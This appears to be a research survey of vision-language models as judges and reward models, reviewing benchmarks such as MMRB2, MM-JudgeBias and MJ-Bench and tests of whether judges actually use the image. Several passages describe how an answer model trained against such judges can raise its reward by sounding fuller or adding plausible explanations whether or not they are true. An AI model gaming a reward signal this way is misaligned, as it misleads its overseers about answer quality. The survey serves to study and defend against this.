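MMRB2's annotators agree 95.6% of the time largely because Hu and colleagues removed the pairs on which they disagreed. Gemini 3 Pro does trail people by 21 points on clear text-to-image pairs, but two people wouldn't necessarily agree on 95% of the pairs in a GRPO group. Many of those pairs would be near-ties with no settled answer, and GRPO would still turn the judge's small score differences into advantages.

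MMRB2's first filter may also make the benchmark understate the mistakes that current VLMs share. It removed a pair whenever the nine judges agreed, before any person had looked at it. If all nine chose the worse image, the filter discarded the pair as easy. Shared mistakes would be the worst ones to train on because a second judge wouldn't catch them.

The filter may slightly favour Gemini 3 Pro as well. Hu and colleagues used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for filtering, but not Gemini 3 Pro. The filter therefore removed only pairs on which GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had agreed with the rest, but it may also have removed some that Gemini 3 Pro would have got wrong. The effect is probably small, since such pairs are easy for most judges.

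### Does a higher score mean a better selector?

Hu and colleagues also tested whether a judge's MMRB2 score predicts how well it selects outputs. For each of the four tasks, they took a stronger and a weaker model, generated eight outputs per prompt and had each of seven judges pick the best in a knockout tournament. They then graded the winners with a separate benchmark for each task. With GPT-5 as the judge, FLUX's score on a text-to-image test rose from 73% to 79%, and GPT-4o's accuracy on a visual reasoning test rose from 32% to 45%. Across judges, the correlation between MMRB2 score and the score of the selected outputs was above 0.8 for every task and model.

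This is good evidence that the benchmark separates weak judges from strong ones. It is weaker evidence that the benchmark can rank judges of similar quality, because a correlation of 0.8 from seven judges has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.97. The eight results support one another, but they share judges, and a more capable VLM tends to do better at both tasks.

The grader can also affect the result. Bhatnagar had an 8B VLM choose the best of 16 images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and compared its choices with single images from a version trained by reinforcement learning. Human raters judged the trained version's images correct 5.5 percentage points more often. The gap was about twice as large when an object detector graded the images. There was no gap when a second VLM graded them, because it accepted more of the first VLM's mistakes than people did. Hu and colleagues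 reduced a related risk by excluding GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as selectors, since benchmarks often use those models as graders.

Reinforcement learning also tests a judge more severely than best-of-eight does, because each update makes the model more likely to produce any flaw that the judge mistakenly rewards. The correlation doesn't show which judges would remain reliable under that training.

### Scores of newer judges

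Later papers have tested newer judges on the two image tasks in MMRB2. Some judges compare both images, and others score each image separately, as judges do in many GRPO runs.

| Judge | Images judged | Text-to-image | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MJ1 | Together | 80.2 | 78.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Together | 72.7 | 73.7 |
| RubricRM, 9B | Together | 72.0 | 75.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Together | 70.8 | 71.7 |
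| GPT-5.4 | Together | 67.5 | 68.5 |
| Thinking Reward Model, 9B | Alone | 67.9 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | Alone | 61.4 | 61.9 |

MJ1 is a version of Qwen3-VL-30B that describes the images before it checks each response against the descriptions. Kumar and colleagues trained it with reinforcement learning, partly rewarding it for keeping its preference when the order of the responses was swapped. It averaged 77.0% over four tasks, compared with 58.5% for the original model and 76.3% for Gemini 3 Pro. Its overall lead over Gemini 3 Pro is within the margin of error, but it is 5.8 points ahead on text-to-image pairs and about 3 points behind on both interleaved generation and reasoning.

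Scores from different papers aren't strictly comparable, since each team writes its own prompts. Hu and colleagues measured Qwen3-VL-235B at 62.0% on text-to-image pairs, while Kan and colleagues measured it at 66.6%. Different prompts may also explain why GPT-5.4 ranks below GPT-5. Kan and colleagues also list Gemini 3.1 Pro at 74.4% and 74.9%, the same figures Hu and colleagues published for Gemini 3 Pro, so these may not be new measurements.

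Judging images one at a time seems to lower accuracy. *VIEScore2* (2026), the source of the GPT-5.6-terra result, also tested Qwen3-VL-8B one image at a time and found accuracies of 56.6% on text-to-image pairs and 57.9% on editing. When Hu and colleagues showed Qwen3-VL-8B both images, it scored 59.4% and 61.7%.

A judge that scores low on MMRB2 can still be useful for training. In *Think Before You Score*, Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026) introduced the Thinking Reward Model, which writes criteria for each image before scoring it. They trained the same image editor separately with this model and with EditScore-72B, which scored only 53.3% on MMRB2's editing pairs. The editor's score on ImgEdit, an editing benchmark, rose from 4.30 to 4.52 with the Thinking Reward Model and to 4.51 with EditScore. MMRB2 contains few easy pairs, but a group of edits in training may include some obvious failures,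 and a judge that recognises only those can still help train the editor to avoid them.

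## Checking whether the judge uses the image

A judge can agree with people fairly often without using the image. If one answer about a photograph is detailed and fluent and the other is half a sentence, the wording alone suggests which one people preferred. Relying on the wording of the question and answer while neglecting the image is called text dominance. An answer model trained with such a judge can raise its reward by sounding better, even if its answers don't match the image. Judges of generated images are less prone to this because the competing images share one prompt, so the text gives no reason to prefer either.

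### Removing the image

The simplest test is to take the image away and see how much worse the judge does. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, call the difference the image reliance score:

image reliance score = accuracy with the image − accuracy without it

On the benchmark from *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, GPT-4o picked the answer people preferred in 66.45% of pairs with the image and 65.46% without it, a difference of 0.99 points. None of the six judges tested gained more than 3 points from the image on that benchmark, or much more than 4 on VL-RewardBench. Two LLaVA models did very slightly better without the image.

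The score compares two totals, so it can hide changes on individual pairs. If the image corrected 10% of a judge's verdicts and made another 9% wrong, the score would be one point even though the image had changed 19% of the verdicts. A score can also be low because the benchmark's better answers are usually recognisable from their wording, in which case the image can add little to the accuracy of even a judge that uses it well.

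### Preferring the fuller answer

Zou and colleagues found a specific pattern in the wording that judges follow. They call an answer more informative if it goes further beyond a minimal reply, by adding explanations, facts, context or examples. GPT-4o compared the two answers in each pair for informativeness without seeing the image, and it agreed with people on 91 of 100 sampled pairs from the *MLLM-as-a-Judge* benchmark. In about 68% of the benchmark's pairs, people had preferred the more informative answer. In the other 32% they had preferred the less informative one, presumably because the fuller answer got something wrong. Informativeness bias is the difference in the judge's accuracy between these two groups:

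informativeness bias = accuracy when the fuller answer is better − accuracy when it is worse

GPT-4o's accuracy was 85.3% on the first group and 26.3% on the second, so its bias was 59 points. Its overall accuracy follows from the mix:

0.68 × 85.3% + 0.32 × 26.3% = 66.4%

With equal numbers of each kind, accuracy would fall to 55.8%, not much better than guessing. A program that always chose the fuller answer would score 68% on the original mix, slightly more than GPT-4o. The second group may be harder, but difficulty alone would move accuracy towards 50%, and 26.3% is far below that. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a smaller bias, at 40.6 points.

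In one example, the question asks for the name of a park. One answer correctly states that the name isn't visible, while the other invents a name and claims it is inscribed on a bench. When Zou and colleagues asked the VLM the question directly, it responded that the image didn't show the name, but as a judge it chose the answer with the invented name.

Informative answers tend to be longer, so part of this bias could be the familiar preference for length. The researchers had GPT-4o pad the shorter answer in each pair with repetition until the two were within five words of each other. This reduced the bias from 59.0 to 44.6 points, so balancing the lengths in a training set, as some developers of critics and reward models do, would remove only part of it. The image has some effect, since the bias grew by up to 18.6 points when the judges couldn't see it.

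### Correcting the answers before comparing them

BIRCH, the correction method from the same paper, has the judge first check both answers against the image and fix or remove anything the image doesn't support. The judge then merges the corrected answers into one reference and compares the original answers with it. For example, if an answer identifies an aircraft as a Boeing 747 but the image is too unclear to show the model, the judge describes it in the reference as a commercial airliner and adds that the exact model can't be confirmed.

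In a simpler version, the judge answers the question and uses its own answer as the reference. The table compares GPT-4o's accuracy under the three methods.

| Method | Fuller answer better | Fuller answer worse | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judging | 85.3% | 26.3% | 66.5% |
| Own answer as reference | 80.7% | 31.8% | 65.1% |
| BIRCH | 90.1% | 45.3% | 75.8% |

Using its own answer as the reference made the judge too strict, because it rejected true details that the answer left out. BIRCH avoids this by having the judge build the reference from the candidate answers, confirming or correcting every detail in them. On VL-RewardBench, BIRCH raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.1% to 67.0%. Weaker VLMs gained less (2.6 points for LLaVA-1.6-34B on the first benchmark), because a judge that misreads the image also writes a poor reference.

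Even with BIRCH, GPT-4o chose the wrong answer more often than the right one when the fuller answer was worse. BIRCH also increased judging time from 3.9 to 7.5 seconds per pair on an 8B model, a considerable slowdown for a GRPO run that needs hundreds of thousands of judgments. Zou and colleagues corrected labelling errors in both benchmarks by hand before testing, so their percentages aren't comparable with those in other papers.

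### Convincing explanations

Two answers that differ in informativeness usually differ in other ways too. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept the answer fixed and changed only the accompanying explanation. The test used 180 questions about charts, medical images and pictures that tend to provoke hallucinations, with 96 wrong answers and 84 right ones. Fourteen judges, most of them recent, rated the answers one at a time on a four-step scale from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". The table shows how often the judges rejected the answers.

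| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

Ordinary justifications misled the judges as much as those that used a persuasion technique such as a threat. The problem was hard to see in overall accuracy, which fell only from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7% because the judges also accepted some right answers they had previously rejected.

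Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates a judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones from its willingness to accept answers in general:

discriminability = z(wrong answers rejected) − z(right answers rejected)

criterion = ½ × [z(wrong answers rejected) + z(right answers rejected)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 16% becomes about −1. Using the averages in the table, discriminability rises only slightly, from 0.54 without an explanation to 0.61 with a plain one. The criterion falls from −0.46 to −0.84, which means the judges' threshold for accepting an answer was much lower.

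The effect on training depends on which answers include explanations. If every answer in a GRPO group has an equally convincing explanation, the judge's extra leniency is roughly the same for all of them and mostly cancels out. If only some answers have explanations, those answers gain an advantage whether they are right or wrong, and the answer model learns to justify its answers more.

Judges sometimes accepted wrong answers even to questions they could answer correctly. On 70 easy questions, they answered correctly 93.2% of the time when asked directly. When shown deliberately wrong answers to the same questions, they rejected 84% of those with no explanation and 77% of those with a persuasive one. Generic filler had little effect, and an explanation taken from a different question made judges stricter, so an explanation has to support the given answer to sway them. Two judges, Gemini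 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more of the wrong answers on the main set when these came with a plain explanation, though explanations did sway Luna on a second set of questions.

Cai and colleagues tried several changes to the prompt, and telling judges to be conservative worked best on average. With that instruction, rejection of wrong answers rose by 22.7 points for Gemma 3 12B but fell by one point for InternVL3.5-8B, so a developer would have to test such an instruction on the particular judge.

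### Blank and mismatched images

A good judge should become less accurate when the image is missing, and it should also lower its score, because it can no longer confirm that the answer is right. *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) tests removing the image along with eight other changes to the judge's input. The benchmark has 1,804 cases, and judges score each answer from 1 to 10 before and after the change.

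Five of the changes take away or contradict something the judge needs. They replace the image with a black one, delete the question, do both, swap in a question from another case, or swap in an image from another case. The score should fall, and the metric, bias deviation, measures how far it falls as a share of the largest possible drop:

bias deviation = (original score − new score) / (original score − 1)

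If an answer's score goes from 9 to 3, the bias deviation is 6/8, or 0.75. A score that rises counts as zero. The other four changes should make no difference: adding a caption to the question, adding an irrelevant picture to a text-only question, altering the image in ways that preserve its meaning, and writing the question or its keywords onto the image. For these, bias conformity measures stability:

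bias conformity = 1 − (size of the change in score / largest possible change)

A score that moves from 9 to 7 has a bias conformity of 1 − 2/8, which is also 0.75. High values are good on both metrics.

The 26 models were fairly stable under the harmless changes, with averages between 0.84 and 0.91. They nearly always detected a swapped question, with an average of 0.98. Their responses to a black or swapped image varied much more, as some models' bias deviations show.

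| Judge | Black image | Swapped image |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.912 | 0.955 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | 0.680 | 0.959 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 0.336 | 0.622 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, with reasoning | 0.291 | 0.809 |
| o3 | 0.276 | 0.337 |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 0.238 | 0.452 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.192 | 0.296 |
| LLaVA-Critic-72B | 0.147 | 0.250 |

Critic training did not solve the problem, and the larger LLaVA-Critic did worse than the smaller one on both tests. General ability doesn't explain the ranking, since o3 and GPT-5.1 are strong reasoning models.

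A low value on the black-image test doesn't always mean the judge is bad. There is no agreed way to grade an answer without its image, and a judge might reasonably treat the black square as a failed upload and grade from the text alone. Claude Haiku 4.5 barely lowered its scores for black images but lowered them sharply for swapped ones, so it evidently compares the answer with the image when there is one. This explanation fits GPT-5.1 less well because it had low values on both tests.

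Forcing judges to give a number doesn't seem to be the main cause of the low values. Lee and colleagues repeated the tests with an option to abstain, which GPT-5 mini used in 17% of cases. On the remaining cases with missing inputs, its average bias deviation was 0.153, down from 0.223 without the option. Telling judges to inspect each input separately before scoring helped more. It raised the average over all nine tests from 0.660 to 0.726 for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking and from 0.612 to 0.645 for GPT-5 mini, but LLaVA-Critic-7B barely improved.

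High values can also mislead, because a judge can react strongly to a missing image while paying less attention to what an image contains. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) reports that four proprietary judges changed their verdicts on 77% of cases when the image was blank, but on only 57% when it came from another case. Four open judges showed the opposite pattern, changing 24% of verdicts with a blank image and 41% with a swapped one. A swapped image is also an easy test, since it usually has nothing to do with the question. A judge that notices a dog in place of a bar chart may still accept an answer that reads a bar as 45 instead of 40.

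### Failing to see and failing to use what it sees

A judge that accepts a false claim about an image may have misread the image, or it may have read the image correctly and accepted the claim anyway. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these cases with two tests. In one, the judge compares a correct answer with a copy that contains a false visual detail. In the other, it answers the underlying question directly. When the judge fails to prefer the correct answer, the paper counts the error as a failure to see if the judge also gets the direct question wrong, and as a failure to use what it saw if it gets that question right.

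Qwen2.5-VL-7B failed on 30.5% of the pairs. A direct question about the relevant image detail separates failures to see (14.0% of pairs), where the model answered it incorrectly, from failures to use what it saw (16.4%), where it answered correctly. The two parts don't add up exactly because of rounding. The second figure may be too high because some correct answers could be lucky guesses. The direct question also points the model to the relevant detail, whereas a judge has to find the error among all the claims in an answer.

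Research on how VLMs answer questions suggests why a judge might not use what it sees. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, gave four small open VLMs a picture and a passage that supported different answers. They modelled each VLM's preference as a weighted sum:

preference for the text's answer = text weight × text evidence + image weight × image evidence + prior preference

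The preference is a log-odds, so zero means that both answers are equally likely and negative values favour the image's answer. Suppose the text evidence is 4, the image evidence is −2.5, their weights are 0.8 and 1.2, and there is no prior preference. The total is 3.2 − 3.0 = 0.2, so the VLM slightly favours the text's answer even though it gives the image 50% more weight. The researchers fitted the weights on cases where they had either blurred the picture or scrambled the passage, and the fitted model explained 69% to 86% of the variation in cases where they had done both.

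Barua and colleagues did not test judges, so the formula may not describe how judges behave, but it shows that the two kinds of failure can overlap. A judge's visual evidence might be strong enough to answer a direct question but too weak to outweigh a confident claim in the answer being judged. A sharper image or a better vision encoder could then reduce both kinds of error, whereas telling the judge to trust the image would only change how much weight it gives the image relative to the answer.

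Park and colleagues tried to reduce both failures through training. They built a dataset of 3,000 examples from correct answers in MMPR, an existing preference dataset. A language model wrote two worse versions of each answer. The first changes a visual detail, such as a colour, a count or a position, but keeps the reasoning plausible. The second has false details and bad reasoning. They then used GRPO to train the judge to rank the correct answer first, then the version with only a false detail, then the version with both faults. The reward is 1 for the right order, 2/3 if two neighbouring answers are swapped, 1/3 if the order is further off, and 0 if it is reversed.

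The resulting model, Perception-Judge, was trained from Flex-Judge, an open 7B judge. Training cut errors on the altered answers from 23.5% to 14.3%, and both kinds of failure fell. The test answers had the same kind of alteration as the training answers, so some improvement was to be expected. On the ordinary *MLLM-as-a-Judge* pairs, accuracy without ties rose only from 62.3% to 64.5%. For a second version, based on Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, it rose from 66.3% to 69.1%.

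Park and colleagues also report that the 7B judge's average correlation with human scores rose from 0.404 to 0.466, compared with 0.439 for GPT-4o. These averages don't seem comparable. GPT-4o's figure is the plain average across 14 datasets, but the 7B judge's plain average rose from 0.30 to 0.35, well below GPT-4o's.

Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning on preference data of any kind. In a separate comparison with 10,000 examples per training set, training on MMPR's ordinary pairs raised the correlation from 0.404 to 0.454. Training instead on pairs with altered visual details raised it to 0.458, and training to rank all three answers raised it to 0.476.

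### Shortcuts learned from preference data

Reward models can learn from their training data to neglect the image. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained reward models based on InternVL2-8B, each on one of three datasets: VLFeedback, RLHF-V and POVID, whose rejected answers are correct answers with hallucinations inserted. The models picked the preferred answer in 91.4% of test pairs from the dataset they were trained on, but in only 68.1% of pairs from the other two.

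The researchers then removed the images from both training and testing. Accuracy on the familiar dataset fell by only 1.2 points on average, so the text alone predicted the labels almost as well as the text and images together. On POVID, the text-only model was right 99.5% of the time. The inserted hallucinations were often descriptions unrelated to the question, which the model could learn to penalise without using the image. Accuracy stayed high on test pairs with balanced lengths, so answer length wasn't the main clue. Any dataset whose wrong answers are edited versions of right ones, including the one behind Perception-Judge, could have the same weakness.

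A reward model trained with images also learned these clues. On an unfamiliar dataset, its accuracy was on average 39.5 points lower on pairs that its text-only counterpart got wrong than on pairs the counterpart got right. Some of this gap may arise because certain pairs are hard for any model, but its size suggests that the two models relied on much the same text.

The remedy uses the twin during training. Li and colleagues train a text-only model alongside the main one and give each pair a weight:

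weight = text-only loss / (text-only loss + main loss)

Suppose the main model scores both answers equally in each of two pairs, for a loss of 0.69. In the first pair, the text-only model scores the preferred answer two points higher than the other, so its loss is 0.13 and the weight is 0.16. In the second, it scores the preferred answer two points lower, so its loss is 2.13 and the weight is 0.76. The second pair counts almost five times as much because the wording alone favors the wrong answer and the main model needs the image to get it right. Developers can discard the text-only model after training, so the reward model takes no more compute to run.

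Average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on familiar ones fell slightly to 90.2%. Selection improved too. InternVL2-8B scored 43.4 on MM-Vet without selection, 39.9 when an ordinary reward model trained on RLHF-V picked the best of 64 answers, and 44.5 when the reweighted version did. GPT-4o graded all these answers, and it itself has a strong informativeness bias when comparing pairs.

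### When the judge misses the edit

A more precise test changes the one detail in the image that decides whether an explanation is right. Suppose a bar in a chart is at 40 and an explanation says it is at 60. The judge should reject the explanation. The tester then redraws the bar at 60, which makes the explanation true, and the judge should accept it. If the verdict stays the same, the judge may be ignoring the image, but Khanbayov and Kurban argue that it may instead have read the original chart correctly and missed only the edit.

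They define two scores. The Verdict Grounding Score measures how often the verdict responds to the edit, beyond its response to saving the image again with no visible change:

Verdict Grounding Score = share of verdicts that change after the edit − share that change after re-saving

The second score, the detection rate, uses only the original image. It is the share of cases in which the judge rates a true explanation above one with a false visual detail.

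The proof assumes that the judge forms its own reading of the bar and that its verdict depends only on whether this reading matches the explanation. On the original chart, it will then rate the true explanation higher exactly when it reads the bar as 40. The detection rate is therefore the probability of reading the original correctly. Similarly, its verdict on the false explanation changes after the edit exactly when it reads the new bar as 60, so the share of changed verdicts is the probability of reading the edited image correctly. Subtracting one score from the other gives:

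detection rate − Verdict Grounding Score = (P(reads original) − P(reads edited)) + share that change after re-saving

If a judge reads 80% of original charts and 50% of edited ones, and changes 5% of its verdicts after re-saving, its detection rate is 0.80 and its Verdict Grounding Score is 0.45. Missed edits account for 0.30 of the 0.35 gap, and instability accounts for the other 0.05. The Verdict Grounding Score can understate how well the judge reads the original, but it can't overstate it unless editing makes the detail easier to read.

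A detection rate clearly above 50% can also show that a judge is using the image. If the two explanations are equally plausible as text, a judge that can't see the image will prefer the true one at most half the time. The full argument also assumes that a misreading of the original never produces the false value. This assumption fails for yes/no details, where the only possible misreading is the false value. Two of the four datasets in the audit have such details.

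The audit tested nine judges on 100 cases from ChartQA, 104 from HallusionBench, 16 from MathVista and 22 from ScienceQA. The table gives averages over the four datasets for seven of the judges.

| Judge | Verdict Grounding Score | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| VisualPRM-8B | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.21 | 0.64 |
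| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | −0.01 | 0.48 |

GPT-4o and InternVL3 detected false details about equally often, although GPT-4o's Verdict Grounding Score was twice as high. The detection rate was at least as high as the Verdict Grounding Score in 35 of the 36 combinations of judge and dataset, including all 18 from the two larger datasets. In six combinations, the detection rate was above 50% while the Verdict Grounding Score was below 0.20, so anyone relying on that score alone might have discarded a judge that does use the image.

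The clearest of these false alarms was Llama 3.2 Vision on ScienceQA, which detected the false detail in all 22 cases but had a Verdict Grounding Score of zero. A follow-up experiment showed that the edit lowered the average score it gave from 8.2 to 6.5, but the scores rarely crossed the threshold between accepting and rejecting. The zero therefore came largely from turning scores into verdicts, which the proof doesn't account for, and didn't mean that the judge ignored the image.

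Some of the other false alarms are based on little evidence. With 22 cases, a judge that guesses could score anywhere from about 29% to 71%, and judges with no image reached 64% on ScienceQA. Even with 100 cases, the margin is about ten points. Khanbayov and Kurban also noticed the pattern before they derived the theory, so they wrote down a prediction and then tested it on a new judge, Qwen3-VL-8B. As predicted, the detection rate was higher on all four datasets. On ChartQA, however, it was only 21%, with a Verdict Grounding Score of 0.04, and neither figure is evidence that this judge uses the chart.

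Two further results are reasons not to rely heavily on either score. For three of the four judges tested, larger edits didn't change more verdicts, though they should have if the judges were failing to respond because the edits were hard to see. Neither score reliably predicted how often a judge picked a visually wrong answer from a pool of candidates. On ChartQA, that rate ranged from 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 71% for Llama 3.2 Vision. The comparison included only eight judges, too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

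### A test procedure

A developer can combine these tests before using a judge for training. The developer first collects about 200 images of the kind the judge will see, each with a correct answer and a copy of that answer with one false visual detail. The two answers should match in length and style. In half the pairs, the false answer should be more informative, so that a judge that simply prefers more informative answers will score 50%.

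The next step is to run the judge on these pairs without the images. Its accuracy should be no better than chance, which for 200 pairs means between about 43% and 57%. If accuracy is higher, the text reveals the answer and the pairs need rewriting. Khanbayov and Kurban had to fix their ScienceQA cases twice for this reason. In the worst version, the false answer named a city that wasn't among the question's multiple-choice options, so judges could reject it without seeing the map.

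The next step is to run the judge with the images and ask it separately about each altered detail. If it misjudges pairs because it can't identify the detail, it needs a stronger VLM or higher-resolution images. If it identifies the detail correctly but still misjudges the pair, BIRCH or an instruction to inspect the image first is worth trying. Accuracy should be reported separately for pairs where the fuller answer is right and pairs where it is wrong, because a judge that is much more accurate on the first group would push the answer model to add detail whether or not it is true.

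If the answers in training will include explanations, the developer should also have the judge rate single answers with and without an explanation, and report the rejection rates for right and wrong answers separately, as Cai and colleagues recommend. The developer can also test the judge on edited images last, but this is optional. A low Verdict Grounding Score is a reason to doubt the judge only if the judge's detection rate on the original images is also low. In the nine-judge audit, results varied more between datasets than between judges, so the developer should retest a judge that passes on photographs before using it to grade answers about charts.

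## Checking what the judge misses in generated images

A judge of generated images has to detect flaws that no text mentions, such as a sixth finger or a misspelled shop sign. If it misses them, its scores provide no training signal to reduce them.

### Why a VLM misses what a person sees at once

A VLM's encoder divides an image into square patches and turns them into tokens for the language model. LLaVA-1.5 shrinks every image to 336 × 336 pixels and makes 576 tokens from it. If the original is 1024 × 1024 pixels, each token covers about 43 × 43 original pixels. A hand 100 pixels across gets five or six tokens, and a finger 20 pixels wide shrinks to less than 7 pixels. Newer VLMs keep more detail. Qwen2.5-VL can use one token for every 28 × 28 pixels of the original, which gives the same hand about 13 tokens.

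The encoder's training matters too. Many VLMs use CLIP or a similar encoder, and the captions it learned from seldom mention which way a dog is facing. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) looked for the resulting gaps by comparing CLIP with DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone. It used "CLIP-blind pairs", which are pairs of images with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2. The paper's test has 150 such pairs, with simple questions about the differences. People answered 95.7% correctly. A model passes a pair only if it answers correctly for both images, so guessing would pass 25% of pairs. Every model except GPT-4V and Gemini did worse than that.

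Bigger encoders helped only with some details. In a related test with 15 pairs for each of nine visual patterns, the original CLIP passed 19.3% of the pairs and the best encoder passed 39.3%. The highest score by any encoder was 66.7% for colour, 40.0% for quantity, and 26.7% each for orientation and text.

VLMs can also answer from what they expect to see rather than what is in the picture. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested five VLMs, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, on images of familiar things with one countable feature changed, such as a dog with five legs or an Adidas logo with four stripes. The models were always right about the unaltered versions, but their accuracy averaged 17.05% on the altered ones and only 2.12% on animals with an extra leg. About three quarters of their answers matched the familiar version. For altered images, they also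 correctly answered only 25.11% of yes/no questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" Checklist rewards rely on such questions, so they might easily miss errors like an extra leg.

A VLM can miss a detail even when its vision encoder has captured it. *Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) introduced BlindTest, a set of seven tasks with simple drawings, on which four leading VLMs averaged 58.07%. They were usually right about whether two circles touched or overlapped (86.7%), but rarely counted a group of overlapping circles correctly (39.4%). The researchers then trained a simple classifier on the encoder outputs of two small open VLMs. It was right at least 99.47% of the time on the two-circle task and another on crossing lines. Vo and colleagues did the same for extra legs and reached 95.26%. The encoder outputs contained the information,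 but the language model failed to use it, which also happens when judges grade text answers.

This is compatible with the CLIP-blind pairs. Two vectors with a similarity of 0.95 still differ slightly, and a classifier trained for one question can learn to detect that difference, though a language model that has to answer any question may not.

Most of these scores come from models released in 2024 or early 2025, so they are a poor guide to what the newest judges miss, though Vo and colleagues found similar mistakes in GPT-5 and Grok-4, the most recent models they tried. BlindTest is still used, for example in *Visual Prompt Discovery via Semantic Exploration* (2026). A developer could test a new judge on BlindTest and the extra-leg images before training with it.

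### MJ-Bench

*MJ-Bench* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2024) tests judges of generated images on four criteria: alignment with the prompt, safety, quality and bias. For the first three, the judge must pick the better of two images. In the alignment pairs, one image gets an object, attribute, action, position or count wrong. The safety pairs contrast a harmful image with a milder version. For quality, the researchers blurred good images or used an inpainting model to distort a face, limb or object.

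In the bias test, the judge rates how likely the person in a picture is to have a certain job or degree subject. The pictures vary in details such as the person's age, race and gender. A pair counts as correct if the two scores are nearly equal.

In the table, the first figure counts ties as errors and the figure in brackets leaves them out.

| Judge | Quality | Safety | Alignment | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
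| CLIP | 34.4 (68.4) | 12.7 (33.3) | 38.1 (59.5) | 57.4 |
| PickScore | 83.8 (89.6) | 37.2 (42.2) | 58.8 (64.6) | 31.0 |
| HPSv2.1 | 67.3 (93.5) | 18.8 (41.3) | 47.3 (70.1) | 55.0 |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 36.8 (62.5) | 27.9 (45.6) | 29.1 (60.3) | 56.3 |
| GPT-4V | 90.4 (96.5) | 26.5 (97.6) | 66.1 (67.0) | 79.0 |
| GPT-4o | 97.6 (98.7) | 35.3 (100.0) | 61.5 (62.5) | 65.8 |
| Gemini Ultra | 55.7 (96.7) | 13.1 (95.1) | 67.2 (69.0) | 55.6 |

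Small scorers trained on human choices beat most open VLMs on alignment and quality, and HPSv2.1 had the highest alignment accuracy when ties are excluded. On safety, PickScore and HPSv2.1 preferred the harmful image more often than the milder one. The proprietary VLMs scored most safety pairs as ties but were almost always right on the rest. Such a judge would rarely reward the wrong image, but it would also provide little training signal on safety. A judge that gave every picture the same score would get 100% on the bias measure, so a high result doesn't necessarily show that a judge is fair. LLaVA-1.5-7B, one of the weaker judges overall, had the best bias result at 83.7%.

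These figures are rough. GPT-4o's detailed safety results are 92.1% on violent or disturbing images and 54.3% on sexual ones, which can't average to 35.3%. Image order also affected some results. InternVL-Chat-V1.5, an open VLM, scored 75.8% on alignment when the better image came first and 34.8% when it came second. Chen, Du and colleagues reversed the order only for open judges, so image order may have raised the proprietary judges' scores too. Chen, Wen and colleagues (2025) add composition and visualisation as criteria in a later version of the benchmark, also called *MJ-Bench*, and find the same division between small scorers and VLMs.

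The researchers also used six judges to label training pairs for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and trained a separate copy with DPO on each judge's labels. People then ranked the six copies' images from 1 (best) to 6, using 100 prompts for each criterion except quality.

| Judge that labelled the pairs | Alignment | Safety | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 2.35 | 2.39 | 2.21 |
| GPT-4o | 2.50 | 1.89 | 2.10 |
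| Gemini Ultra | 2.54 | 1.64 | 2.44 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2.62 | 2.10 | 2.86 |
| GPT-4V | 2.68 | 1.94 | 2.57 |
| InternVL-Chat-V1.5 | 3.05 | 2.35 | 2.70 |

GPT-4o came first or second on every criterion. HPSv2.1, which is far cheaper to run, produced the best generator for alignment and the worst for safety, as its test scores would suggest. But the ranking left out the original generator, so it shows only which judge's labels worked better, not whether any generator improved. In a further comparison of three judges, the researchers replaced DPO with reinforcement learning. The average rank of the generator trained with GPT-4o hardly changed (2.20 to 2.28), while the average rank of the generator trained with Claude 3 Opus worsened from 3.00 to 5.17. A weak judge may therefore do more harm in reinforcement learning than in DPO.

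### Accuracy on each kind of defect

MJ-Bench also breaks down alignment and quality results by type of flaw. These figures count ties as errors, so a score below 50% can mean that the judge often rated the images as tied.

| Flaw | Pairs | CLIP | PickScore | GPT-4V | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong count | 55 | 55.4 | 67.9 | 73.2 | 67.9 |
| Wrong position | 75 | 43.4 | 59.2 | 67.1 | 63.2 |
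| Wrong attribute | 229 | 45.9 | 60.3 | 62.9 | 57.2 |
| Distorted face | 169 | 26.6 | 83.4 | 87.6 | 99.4 |
| Distorted limb | 152 | 17.2 | 68.2 | 57.6 | 78.2 |
| Distorted object | 100 | 34.0 | 92.1 | 83.1 | 100.0 |
| Blur | 700 | 56.7 | 86.6 | 99.2 | 100.0 |

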